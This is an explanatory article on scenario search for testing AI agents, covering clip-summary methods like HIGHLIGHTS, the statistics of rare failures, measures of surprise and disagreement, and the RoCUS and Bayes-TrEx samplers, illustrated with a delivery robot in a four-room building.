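# Searching for scenarios that expose surprising or failing agent behavior to human reviewers

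## What scenario search is and why recorded behavior is not enough

Scenario search is a family of methods for testing artificial agents. A program varies the agent's environment, looks for settings where the agent fails or behaves unexpectedly, and passes recordings of those runs to a person judging the agent. The methods draw on safety testing of cars and aircraft, research on explaining reinforcement learning agents, and, more recently, the evaluation of large language models. They exist because people usually judge an agent by watching it do its ordinary work, where a rare failure may never appear.

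### A delivery robot

An agent is a system that observes an environment and acts in it over many steps. Suppose a robot carries parcels through a building with four rooms in a two-by-two grid. It picks up each parcel in the northwest room and takes it to a desk in the southeast room, and it can go through either the southwest or the northeast room. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose each action, is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements.

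A scenario specifies which doors in the building are open, where the furniture and the robot start, and how the people inside move. A rollout is one run of the robot in one scenario, ending with a delivery or at a time limit. Engineers mostly produce rollouts in a simulator, a program that computes how the surroundings respond to each movement, because simulated collisions hurt nobody. A scenario distribution gives the probability of each scenario where the robot will work. In this building, the door to the southwest room is open for 999 deliveries in 1,000, and the robot goes through it and delivers the parcel. For the remaining delivery, the door is locked. The only remaining route is through the northeast room, which the robot never entered in training, and it drives in circles there until time runs out.

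The reviewer who must decide whether to allow the robot into the building has a mental model of it, a set of beliefs about how it behaves. Researchers measure such a model by the predictions a person makes from it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) showed people clips of an agent and then asked them which of three continuations was the agent's own, or whether the agent would succeed from a new starting point. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that people with an inaccurate model may trust a robot too little and interfere when it needs no help, or trust it too much and rely on it in situations it cannot handle. A reviewer cannot identify those situations from hearing that the robot delivers 99.9 percent of its parcels, just as a passenger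 cannot identify them from hearing that a car has driven a million miles without an accident.

### What clips from the record can show

Watching every rollout takes too long, so researchers select clips. A passive summary consists of clips of what the agent has already done, made without changing its environment. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) formalized the problem as choosing *k* clips from the traces of an agent's past runs, each showing *l* consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them.

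Their algorithm, which shares the paper's name, picks the moments where the choice of action matters most. It relies on Q-values. Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the total future reward it will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on with its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best action and the worst:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A driver who misses a turn in a city can usually take the next one and arrive at about the same time, so the gap is small. Missing a highway exit means a long detour, so the gap is large. HIGHLIGHTS computes this gap at every step while the agent runs and uses it to measure the state's importance. It adds a state to the summary if there is room, or if the state is more important than the least important one there, which it then replaces. It also keeps the states shortly before and after, to give the viewer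 context. For agents playing a version of Pac-Man, Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, from 50 simulated games. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary, to avoid filling the summary with near-identical clips, such as five escapes from a ghost. Viewers of HIGHLIGHTS clips picked the better of two agents more often than viewers of random clips did.

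Huang and colleagues select "critical states", in which the policy strongly prefers one action or a few. Under one of their definitions, a state is critical when the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible actions, falls below a threshold. This suits policies whose training rewards them for acting randomly wherever the choice makes little difference. Under the other definition, which proved more reliable in practice, a state is critical when the best Q-value exceeds the average Q-value by more than a threshold. This is close to the HIGHLIGHTS rule, but the two can disagree. If three of four actions have a Q-value of 10 and the fourth has a Q-value of 0, HIGHLIGHTS gives the state an importance of 10, while the gap between best and average is only 2.5. For a driving policy, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 timesteps, kept the most critical 10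 percent, grouped these into ten clusters of similar states and showed the most critical state from each.

Later work has added other selection rules. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers how often a state occurs, among other things, and tries to make the final set of clips as diverse as possible. HIGHLIGHTS is still in use, as the baseline for a user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

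All these rules rank states that the agent has visited. Suppose the delivery robot's record consists of 50 rollouts, the number of games in the Pac-Man experiments. There is a 95 percent chance that the southwest door was open every time. If it was, no frame shows the robot in the northeast room, and ranking the frames cannot produce one. Frost and colleagues demonstrated this in a very similar layout, a simulated grid of four connected rooms. They recorded the agent starting from one room and asked people how it would behave when it started from another. Neither the random clips nor the critical-state clips showed the agent in that other room.

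Even if the locked door does occur in one of the 50 rollouts, the summary may leave it out. Clips are selected using the robot's own Q-values, and in a room the robot does not know, those values may be nearly equal for every action, which would make the computed importance close to zero. Amir and Amir acknowledge more generally that a poor agent may fail to recognize states that people would consider important. Huang and colleagues rely partly on the viewer to notice what is missing, such as a clip of the car stopping at a red light, and they acknowledge that this is a lot to ask. Summaries can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents of very different overall ability may produce similar HIGHLIGHTS clips because they act alike in the few states that matter most to both.

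### How many rollouts it takes

The obvious remedy is to record more. If rollouts are independent draws from the scenario distribution, and each fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* of them contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a robot that fails once in 1,000 deliveries:

| Rollouts watched in full | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 20 | 98% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
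| 3,000 | 5% |

So a reviewer who watches 20 random deliveries will see a spotless robot 98 times in 100.

The same formula shows how many rollouts a tester needs to be confident that a failure rate is below some small number ε. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) puts the minimum at about 1/ε, but an agent whose true rate is exactly ε still has a 37 percent chance of completing that many rollouts without a failure. (The paper's appendix puts the chance of no failures in 2/p rollouts, where p is the failure rate, above 50 percent, but the formula printed beside it gives the 14 percent in the table.) For 95 percent confidence, the tester needs about 3/ε rollouts without a failure, a result known as the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. At that confidence level, the delivery robot would need about 3,000 runs without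 a failure to support the claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs.

Three thousand simulated deliveries are easy to run, but other agents fail far less often or are much harder to test. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and a typical version fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 95 percent chance of seeing even one fall required more than 300,000 episodes, more than the humanoid's entire training. For cars on real roads, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND Corporation calculation that demonstrating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95 percent confidence would take 275 million failure-free miles.

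Recorded behavior can miss rare failures even in language models, which handle so many requests that a developer can record far more behavior than any robot produces. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a candidate model write the next reply. Across about 1.3 million conversations, this predicted the rates of known kinds of misbehavior fairly well. But a misbehavior that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 12 percent chance of appearing in a sample that size, and Williams and colleagues still consider deliberate stress tests crucial for rare cases. At one billion requests, a one-in-10-million failure happens about 100 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may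 look safe in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests.

Another reason not to be reassured by a low measured failure rate is that it applies to only one scenario distribution. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, observes that failures too rare to detect by random sampling can become much more likely when conditions change. If the building's managers keep the southwest door locked, the robot goes from failing one delivery in 1,000 to failing every delivery, even though its policy hasn't changed.

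### The search loop

In scenario search, by contrast, a program can try the locked door as one of its scenarios, and it uses the result of each rollout to choose the next. Most methods fit the following loop, though they differ considerably in how they carry out each step.

1. State an objective, the number that the search tries to raise. For the robot this could be the distance still separating it from the desk when time runs out.
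2. Propose a scenario by setting the doors, the furniture and the starting position.
3. Run the agent in the simulator to get a rollout.
4. Score the rollout on the objective.
5. Keep the scenario as a basis for further proposals, or change it, and return to step 2 until a failure appears, the budget runs out or the search has covered enough of the possibilities.
6. Show a selection of the rollouts to the reviewer.

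The first five steps follow the general procedure in Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review of testing methods for systems such as cars and aircraft. They write the objective as a cost to minimize, so that a low cost means danger, and for collisions the usual cost is the closest distance between two vehicles. The advantage of a graded score over a plain pass or fail is that it separates a near miss from a comfortable success. When only one rollout in 1,000 fails, a pass-or-fail score reads "pass" almost everywhere and gives the search nothing to follow. (One way around this is to learn from the failures of weaker agents.)

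The loop treats the agent as a black box, running it and observing the outcome without needing to know how the policy works inside. The drawback, as Corso and colleagues explain, is that finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists, although confidence grows with the number of scenarios tried. Formal verification can prove that no failure exists because it reasons over every possible execution, but it has difficulty with large systems.

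Step 6 comes from the work on summaries. A passive summary runs the agent and selects clips without changing the scenarios. Frost and colleagues added a step in which a second, exploring policy steers the agent somewhere it does not normally go, and the clip shows what the agent does from there.

### What the search is for

How a tester should propose scenarios and choose which to keep depends on what they want to learn. A developer hunting for bugs wants to find any failure quickly. Corso and colleagues call this falsification, and it ends with the first counterexample. Uesato and colleagues describe the ideal search for this purpose. If the tester already knew how likely the agent was to fail in every scenario, the search would repeat the one where failure was most likely until the agent failed. Real methods also often converge on one failure, such as the most severe or the most likely,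 and leave the rest unexplored, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. Such a search would stop after finding that the robot circles when the southwest door is locked, and might never find that the robot also gets stuck behind a trolley.

Someone deciding whether to approve the robot needs to know how often it fails in real use, which a count of failures from the search doesn't measure. Suppose a tester locks the door in half of 1,000 rollouts and the robot fails 500 times, so its failure rate appears to be 50 percent. Importance sampling, described in DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, corrects this by weighting each outcome by its scenario's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. The locked door has a real probability of 0.001 and a test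 probability of 0.5, so each failure counts for 0.002. The 500 failures add up to 1, and dividing by 1,000 rollouts gives the true rate of one in 1,000. This works only when the tester knows both probabilities, and many searches don't track them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) criticize automated searches for prompts that make language models misbehave because they show where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is. An estimate of the rate also has to cover every kind of failure, including the one with the trolley, whereas a bug hunt can stop after finding one.

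Teaching a reviewer what to expect is a different task, and the formulas in the testing literature do not cover it. In the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues treat explainability separately from falsification and the estimation of failure probability. A reviewer who sees only the locked-door clips will learn that the robot can fail and may well conclude that it usually does. Amir and Amir raised this worry about their own summaries, and proposed that a summary should convey how likely each state is, so that viewers do not give single events too much or too little weight. Frost and colleagues aim for clips that resemble the situations the agent will meet in use. When nobody knows what those will be, they spread the clips evenly over all the states the agent could reach. That seems a sensible default, but it gives as much attention to a room the reviewer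 already understands as to one where the robot is lost. A failure that the reviewer could have predicted also adds nothing to the reviewer's mental model of the robot, however bad it looks.

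## Deciding what counts as surprising

A search looks for scenarios that score high on its objective, and it finds other problems only by accident. If the tester of the delivery robot scores only how far the robot ends up from the desk, the search will favor scenarios with locked doors and pass over a delivery in which the robot arrives on time after nearly hitting someone. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand what is worth showing to a reviewer.

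"Surprising" is too vague a criterion because a rollout can depart from several things. It can depart from the designer's goal, as when the parcel never arrives, or from the agent's usual behavior, as when a robot that normally keeps to the middle of a room stays close to the wall. It can also depart from what a particular reviewer predicted. A rollout can be surprising in one of these senses but not the others. If a robot hits the same door frame on every delivery, it departs from its designer's goal, but this is its usual behavior, and within a day nobody in the building is surprised. *Surprise* (2013), a cognitive-science paper, notes that calling an event "abnormal" presupposes a norm, while calling it "unexpected" suggests that somebody had an expectation. According to *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), a study of road traffic, how surprising an observation is can vary between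 observers, and for the same observer at different times.

### Failure and low reward

The designer's goal usually exists already as a reward function, so the simplest objective is the total reward with its sign reversed:

f(τ) = −Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

Here τ is the rollout, rₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Searching for low reward works only as well as the reward function does. For *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio trained agents to play Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping onto logs. They gave one agent a penalty of 10,000 for falling into the river, twice the reward for reaching the far side. In 2,000 test games, the agent never drowned, but it never got past the first level. A search for low reward under that function would rank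 a single drowning as far worse than a whole game wasted on the bank. A tester who suspects the reward function needs a separate measure of success, such as the level reached.

### Behavior along the path

A robot's reward leaves out much of what matters about its movement. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2020), which presents a method for finding scenarios in which a robot shows a chosen behavior, calls a behavior intentional if the robot's controller explicitly optimizes it and emergent otherwise. If a robot arm is rewarded only for getting its hand close to a target, the final distance is intentional and smoothness is emergent, so the arm may move smoothly to some targets and jerkily to others.

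To search for emergent behavior, the tester needs a behavior function, a formula that turns a rollout into a number. Many of those in RoCUS are line integrals. They assign a value V(x) to each point *x* on the path, add up the values along the path, and usually divide by its length ‖τ‖ to get an average:

b(τ) = (1/‖τ‖) ∫_τ V(x) ds

| Behavior | V(x) at each point of the path |
|---|---|
| Jerk | Size of the rate of change of acceleration |
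| Obstacle clearance | Distance to the nearest obstacle |
| Straight-line deviation | Distance from the straight line between start and finish |
| Legibility | Probability of the robot's true goal, given where the robot is |

Zhou and colleagues measured legibility in a navigation task as the cosine of the angle between the robot's direction of travel and the direction to its target. The cosine is 1 when the robot heads straight for the target and −1 when it heads directly away.

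The tester also has to say which values are interesting. These may be the extremes or one particular value, such as a commute of exactly an hour. When looking for extremes, Zhou and colleagues first standardize the behavior, subtracting its average over ordinary scenarios and dividing by its standard deviation. If the delivery robot keeps 0.8 meters from obstacles on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, then a run at 0.2 meters is three standard deviations below normal. That measures surprise in the sense of a departure from usual behavior. (The RoCUS sampler weighs it against how likely the scenario is.)

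### The agent's own uncertainty

Another approach is to look for states in which the agent has no clear preference among its actions. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, a toolkit for analyzing trained agents, measure this by normalized entropy:

J(s) = −(1/log n) Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The policy chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability π(a|s), and *n* is the number of actions. J is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and 1 when all are equally likely. If a robot has four possible moves and chooses one with 97 percent probability and the others with 1 percent each, J is about 0.12.

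A search for uncertainty selects states with high entropy, whereas Huang and colleagues use low entropy to pick out critical states. A simpler but less informative measure is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely actions, or between the two highest Q-values. The gap is 0 whether the robot splits its probability evenly between two of the four moves or among all four, while J is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

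IxDRL also includes a measure of how far events depart from the agent's own estimates:

I(t) = rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

V(s) is now the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from state *s*. Suppose the robot's estimate is 80 as it approaches the southwest door and 10 once it detects the lock. With no reward for that step and no discounting, I is −70. A drop like this can expose a problem even when the robot chooses its actions confidently.

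Uncertainty is a poor guide to failure on its own. An agent can be confidently wrong, and it can be uncertain between two equally good actions. *Interestingness Elements* points out that an entropy measure detects nothing when behavior is highly deterministic. In its user study, people who saw only the best Frogger agent's uncertain moments tended to underrate it.

### Disagreement between two agents

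A tester with two agents, or two versions of one, can compare them. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir define a disagreement state as a state where the two policies choose different actions, π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s). Their algorithm runs one agent, called the Leader, and checks at each step what the other would do. When their actions differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, then the program returns to the disagreement state and continues with the Leader. The agents then swap roles, because the Leader determines which states the run reaches.

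Many disagreements are trivial. Two cars may overtake a third on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore scores a disagreement by where it leads:

Im = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

where s₁ and s₂ are the states the agents reach after the same number of steps. V here is the sum of both agents' valuations, rescaled so that each agent's Q-values run from 0 to 1. The score is high when both agents consider one outcome good and the other bad.

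In an experiment with 74 people, those who saw disagreement clips picked the better Frogger agent more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, for all three pairs of agents. In a second experiment, where people described how simulated drivers differed, disagreement clips had a significant advantage in only one of two comparisons. That advantage arose mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

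*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) used disagreement between policies to choose the scenario. In the study, 280 people corrected an agent in a small grid world and then judged whether the updated agent was better. Some participants saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given their corrections. Others saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When the update had made the agent worse overall, 72.7 percent of judgments were right with the board where scores differed most, compared with 42.0 percent with the original board, which is worse than a coin toss. The original board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board.

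Looking for disagreement misses failures that agents share, though. If both versions of the delivery robot get lost in the northeast room, comparing them won't reveal the problem.

### What the reviewer expects

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed an objective that, unlike those above, depends on who is watching. They assume that a robot maximizes a weighted sum of features, and that a learner knows the features but not the weights. In their delivery task, the features are crossing mud, recharging the battery and taking a step, with weights in the ratio −3 to 3.5 to −1. They model the learner's beliefs as the set B of weightings that fit everything the learner has seen so far.

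Suppose the robot takes two extra steps to avoid some mud, when the learner expected it to drive straight through. Let μ_robot count the features along the robot's path and μ_expected count them along the path the learner had in mind. Since the robot chose its own path, the true weights *w* must satisfy:

w · (μ_robot − μ_expected) ≥ 0

The robot takes two extra steps to avoid one mud crossing, so the penalty for crossing mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. A second demonstration of the same kind would teach the learner little. A better choice is a layout where avoiding the mud would take four extra steps. The learner now knows that mud carries a penalty and may well expect another detour, but the robot drives through because the penalty for crossing equals that of only three steps. The learner can conclude that the penalty for crossing lies between that of two steps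 and that of four.

The program finds such layouts in four steps:

1. Draw a sample of weightings from B, each representing something the learner might believe.
2. For every available layout, compute the path that a robot with each of these weightings would take.
3. Compare these expected paths with the real robot's path, and work out which weightings the learner could rule out after seeing it.
4. Show the layout with the highest ratio of the area of B before the demonstration to its area afterwards. Then update B and repeat until no layout rules out anything more.

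If the learner considers every weighting in B equally likely, the logarithm of this ratio equals the Bayesian surprise, which is the size of the change in an observer's beliefs after seeing what happened. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) names Bayesian surprise and Shannon surprise as the main measures in use. Shannon surprise is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the observer gave to what happened.

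Lee and colleagues tested the method on 216 people, who watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three tasks and then predicted the robot's path in new layouts. The comparison group saw demonstrations chosen by an older method, which considers only alternatives that differ from the robot's path by a single action. The new method's group got 44 percent right on the hardest layouts, against 37 percent for the comparison group, but only 83 percent on the easiest, against 90 percent. The groups did not differ significantly overall, and the new method took more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected.

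The model of beliefs better predicted which layouts people would get wrong. It rates a layout as hard when few of the weightings a learner might hold lead to the robot's actual path. People predicted 86 percent of the paths correctly in the layouts rated easiest, 71 percent in the middle group and 40 percent in those rated hardest.

The method calculates what a learner ought to believe after each demonstration but never checks whether the learner believes it. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adds tests during the teaching and uses people's answers to correct the estimate of what they believe. It measures regret, the reward that a person's predicted path would lose compared with the best path. In a study that recruited 206 people, average regret was 0.24 with the full method and 0.42 with demonstrations chosen in advance,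 a reduction of 43 percent. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in both groups, so extra practice does not explain the gain. The improvement was mostly on the harder of two tasks, and people taught with the full method did not rate their own understanding any higher.

A more serious limitation for finding failures is the assumption that the robot always acts optimally for some set of weights. A robot that drives in circles until time runs out may not be acting optimally for any weights available to the learner.

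### Four deliveries ranked five ways

Suppose the tester has four rollouts of the delivery robot. The robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one point per second, with a limit of 120 seconds.

- **Locked door:** the southwest door is locked, and the robot circles in the northeast room until time runs out.
- **Crowd:** people are standing in the southwest room. The robot squeezes past them and delivers in 40 seconds, where the previous version waited for them to move and took 80.
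- **Table:** a table blocks the way, with equally long routes on either side. The robot hesitates, then delivers in 50 seconds.
- **Mat:** the robot goes around a harmless doormat and delivers in 55 seconds. The previous version drove over it.

The reviewer had already seen a clip of the locked door and gave the robot's actual behavior there a 90 percent chance. For the other rollouts, the reviewer gave the actual behavior a 25, 50 and 5 percent chance, respectively. The table shows each score, with its rank in brackets (1 is the most surprising).

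| Rollout | Reward | Average clearance | Highest entropy J | Score gap between versions | Reviewer's surprise, −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | −120 (1) | 0.9 m (4) | 0.6 (2) | 0 (4) | 0.2 (4) |
| Crowd | 60 (4) | 0.2 m (1) | 0.1 (4) | 40 (1) | 2.0 (2) |
| Table | 50 (3) | 0.4 m (2) | 0.9 (1) | 2 (3) | 1.0 (3) |
| Mat | 45 (2) | 0.5 m (3) | 0.2 (3) | 15 (2) | 4.3 (1) |

The rankings all differ, and the ranking by clearance is the reverse of the ranking by reward. The robot earns its highest reward by brushing past people, so a search for low reward would show that rollout last. The surprise values in the final column also depend on the reviewer. Someone who had never heard of the locked door might give the circling a 1 percent chance, which would raise its surprise to 6.6 and move it from last place to first.

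### Failures that nobody thought to score

Now suppose the robot also leaves every fire door open behind it. This doesn't affect reward, clearance or entropy. If the previous version did the same, comparing the two versions won't reveal it, and neither will the reviewer's answers, because the reviewer was asked only about routes. A tester could add a behavior function for fire doors, but only after thinking of the problem.

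One partial remedy is to look for rollouts that differ from one another, whatever they score. *Interestingness Elements* keeps the set of clips that maximizes this product, where *d* is the distance between two clips:

max d(sᵢ, sⱼ) × min d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

A single pair of near-duplicates makes the second factor almost zero, so every item in the set has to differ from the others. *RACCER* (2023) describes a user study of game-playing agents that needed this kind of variety. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected mostly states in which the agent should shoot, so the researchers changed it to include states with a wider range of Q-values.

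But somebody still has to define the distance. *Interestingness Elements* used the difference in game score. By that measure, two deliveries with equal scores are identical even if the robot closes the fire doors in only one. Variety can also confuse people. Viewers in that study were least confident when a summary contained one clip of every type.

The other partial remedy is open-ended judging, in which someone inspects the rollouts and reports anything odd. Zhou and colleagues were searching for nearly straight paths when they noticed that a controller trained by imitation mostly passed obstacles on the left. None of their behavior functions measured which side it took. A language model could inspect far more rollouts than a person can, but its judgments of what is normal may differ from the reviewer's. Either judge can only comment on the rollouts the search has produced, so neither will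 discover that the robot doesn't close the fire doors if they are already propped open in every scenario.

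## Sampling likely scenarios that produce a chosen behavior

A program that searches for the highest value of a tester's chosen behavior function will often find extreme behavior in a scenario that the agent will almost never encounter. Zhou and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that swerves badly when it encounters a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. If the car will drive only in New York City, the tester would learn more from a milder swerve at lower speed when a pedestrian steps toward the car.

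Their RoCUS sampler weighs the behavior against how likely the scenario is, using Bayes' rule:

p(scenario | behavior) ∝ p(behavior | scenario) × p(scenario)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, p(scenario), is the scenario distribution. The likelihood, p(behavior | scenario), is a score for how closely the agent's behavior matches what the tester asked for. Their product, and therefore the posterior, is large only for scenarios that are reasonably likely and produce a reasonably close match. The program samples scenarios from the posterior, so the reviewer sees a varied set rather than only the most extreme case.

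### Images that give a classifier a chosen confidence

RoCUS adapts an earlier method for image classifiers, where there is no rollout to complicate matters. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, search for realistic images that give a classifier a chosen confidence. If f(x) is the classifier's confidence that image *x* belongs to some class, and *c* is the confidence the tester wants, the exact posterior is:

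p(x | f(x) = c) ∝ p(x) · 1[f(x) = c]

The last factor is 1 if the confidence equals *c* exactly and 0 otherwise, which makes this posterior practically impossible to sample. Sampling programs usually move from one image to a similar one and compare their posterior values, but here almost every image has a value of 0. If the target is 100 percent, images at 60 and 70 percent both have a value of 0, so comparing them doesn't show that the second is closer to the target. Methods that follow the slope of the posterior also fail, because the slope is 0 too.

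Booth and colleagues therefore relax the condition. They act as if someone had measured the confidence with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and ask for images where the measured value is *c*:

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · exp(−(f(x) − c)² / 2σ²)

They set σ to 0.05. With a target of 100 percent, an image at 95 percent confidence has a likelihood of 0.61, and one at 90 percent has 0.14. The likelihood can now guide sampling even far from the target, since an image at 70 percent has a likelihood more than a million times higher than one at 60 percent. A smaller σ brings the samples closer to the exact target but makes them harder to find, while a very large σ returns ordinary images.

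Booth and colleagues ran one of their tests on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. They defined a distribution of scenes without spheres and looked for pictures that the classifier labeled with high confidence as containing exactly one sphere, so every such label had to be wrong. For one picture of cubes and cylinders, the classifier's confidence that there was a sphere was 97.1 percent. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the classifier's answer, highlighted a small red cylinder. When they removed the cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1 percent.

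Ordinary test images reveal few high-confidence errors. In 15,000 CLEVR test images, Booth and colleagues found 28 across the four kinds they looked for. In none of these had the model wrongly detected two cylinders, though images from their sampler did cause that error. In a test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, 84 images appeared to be high-confidence errors, but 60 of them were mislabeled.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the behavior may be rare or the sampler may be bad at finding it. Booth and colleagues looked for sharp, realistic images that left a classifier undecided between two digits, and rarely found any. To test the sampler, they deliberately trained a second classifier to be undecided, and the same sampler found examples for all ten pairs of digits they tried. They concluded that the original classifier was seldom undecided about sharp images. A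 tester could check a search on a robot in the same way, by planting a known fault and seeing whether the search finds it.

### From images to robots

For a robot, let *x* stand for a scenario and b(x) for the value of the behavior function in the resulting rollout. RoCUS has two modes. In matching mode, the tester names a target value b\*, and the posterior has the same form as before:

p(x | b\*) ∝ p(x) · exp(−(b(x) − b\*)² / 2σ²)

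This assumes that a scenario always leads to the same rollout. If the robot's controller makes random choices, RoCUS samples the random numbers together with the scenario, so each combination determines one rollout.

Maximal mode is for behaviors without a natural target, such as jerkiness, where the tester simply wants a lot of it. RoCUS takes the standardized behavior b₀, the number of standard deviations above average, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

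β = 1 / (1 + e^(−b₀))

The target is then β = 1. An average rollout has a β of 0.5, one three standard deviations above average has 0.95, and one six above has 0.998. The last two are close, so the program gains little by switching from a common scenario to a much rarer one that is slightly more extreme. To look for unusually low values, such as those in close passes, the tester first reverses the sign of the behavior.

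In Bayes-TrEx the tester has to choose σ directly, which is awkward for robots because a sensible value depends on the behavior and its units. RoCUS asks for a fraction α instead. It runs the robot in random scenarios from the prior and sets σ so that a fraction α of the behavior values fall between b\* − √3σ and b\* + √3σ. Suppose the delivery robot's tester wants nearly straight paths, so the target deviation from a straight line is 0, and chooses an α of 0.1. If 100 of 1,000 random deliveries deviate by less than 0.35 meters, then √3σ = 0.35 and σ is about 0.2. (In maximal mode, the range runs from 1 − √3σ to 1.)

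The √3 appears because a flat distribution of that width has standard deviation σ. If the likelihood were flat inside the range and zero outside, sampling from the posterior would mean running random scenarios and keeping the fraction α that landed inside. An α of 0.1 therefore corresponds roughly to keeping the tenth of ordinary rollouts closest to the target. Switching from meters to centimeters multiplies σ by 100 but leaves the samples unchanged.

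### The sampling loop

Computing the posterior of every scenario is infeasible, so RoCUS uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which moves from scenario to scenario and spends more steps where the posterior is high. It works as follows.

1. Start an empty list of samples and compute σ from α.
2. Pick a random starting scenario *x*.
3. Change *x* slightly to get a proposal x′. Compute p_for, the probability of proposing x′ from *x*, and p_rev, the probability of proposing *x* from x′.
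4. Run the robot in the new scenario, and multiply prior by likelihood for each of the two. Call the results *p* for *x* and p′ for x′.
5. Compute the acceptance ratio a = (p′ · p_rev) / (p · p_for).
6. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below *a*, move to x′. Otherwise stay at *x*.
7. Add the current scenario to the list, even if it is already there, and return to step 3 until the list has *N* entries.
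8. Discard the early entries, known as the burn-in, because they still depend on the starting point. If neighboring entries are too similar, keep only every tenth, say.

Suppose the tester of the delivery robot is looking for straight paths, with a target of 0 and a σ of 0.2. The robot deviates by 0.4 meters in the current scenario and 0.1 in the proposed one. The likelihoods are:

- Current: exp(−0.4² / 0.08) = exp(−2) ≈ 0.135
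- Proposed: exp(−0.1² / 0.08) = exp(−0.125) ≈ 0.882

The proposal matches the target about 6.5 times better. If it is also ten times rarer under the prior, and the proposal probabilities are equal in both directions, then *a* is about 0.65 and the program moves with 65 percent probability. For the return step, *a* is 1/0.65, or about 1.5, so the program would always move back if that step were proposed. The better match makes up for only part of the rarity, so over a long run the program spends about 0.65 times as long in the rare scenario as in the common one.

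Step 5 uses only ratios, so the unknown constant omitted by the ∝ sign cancels. The proposal probabilities usually cancel as well. They don't cancel when, for instance, an obstacle is near the edge of the area where the program may place it, because the program then has fewer places to move it.

### What the samples revealed

Zhou and colleagues tested RoCUS in a square arena where a robot crosses from the lower left corner to the upper right, past obstacles built from 15 randomly placed points. They tried three controllers. The first is a neural network trained to imitate example paths. The second is a dynamical system that steers the robot straight toward the target and uses a formula to deflect it around obstacles. The third is a planner called RRT, which grows a tree of random collision-free moves until a branch reaches the target. The table gives the average behavior in ordinary scenarios,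 then in the sampled ones.

| Behavior sought | Imitation learner | Dynamical system | RRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line deviation near 0 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Obstacle clearance near 0 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
| Highest obstacle clearance | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.312 → 0.442 |
| Lowest legibility | 0.877 → 0.784 | 0.819 → 0.650 | 0.798 → 0.669 |

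Every average moved in the requested direction, though some moved only slightly. Deviation fell by about two thirds for the dynamical system and RRT but by only a fifth for the imitation learner.

The more useful findings came from plotting the samples. The plots showed Zhou and colleagues that the imitation learner tended to pass obstacles on the left. They restarted the sampler many times to rule out an unlucky run, and the bias appeared every time. Nothing in the network's design favors a side, so they attributed the bias to chance in the training data or the training itself.

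A map of the obstacles in the sampled scenarios showed them right beside the imitation learner's path. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which were RRT paths that they had smoothed by repeatedly moving each point to the midpoint of its neighbors. This smoothing pulls a path tight around the obstacles, and the network learned to drive that way. The table fits this explanation, since the imitation learner has the lowest clearance of the three controllers in ordinary scenarios. A real robot with slightly imprecise motors, driving this close to obstacles, could well hit one.

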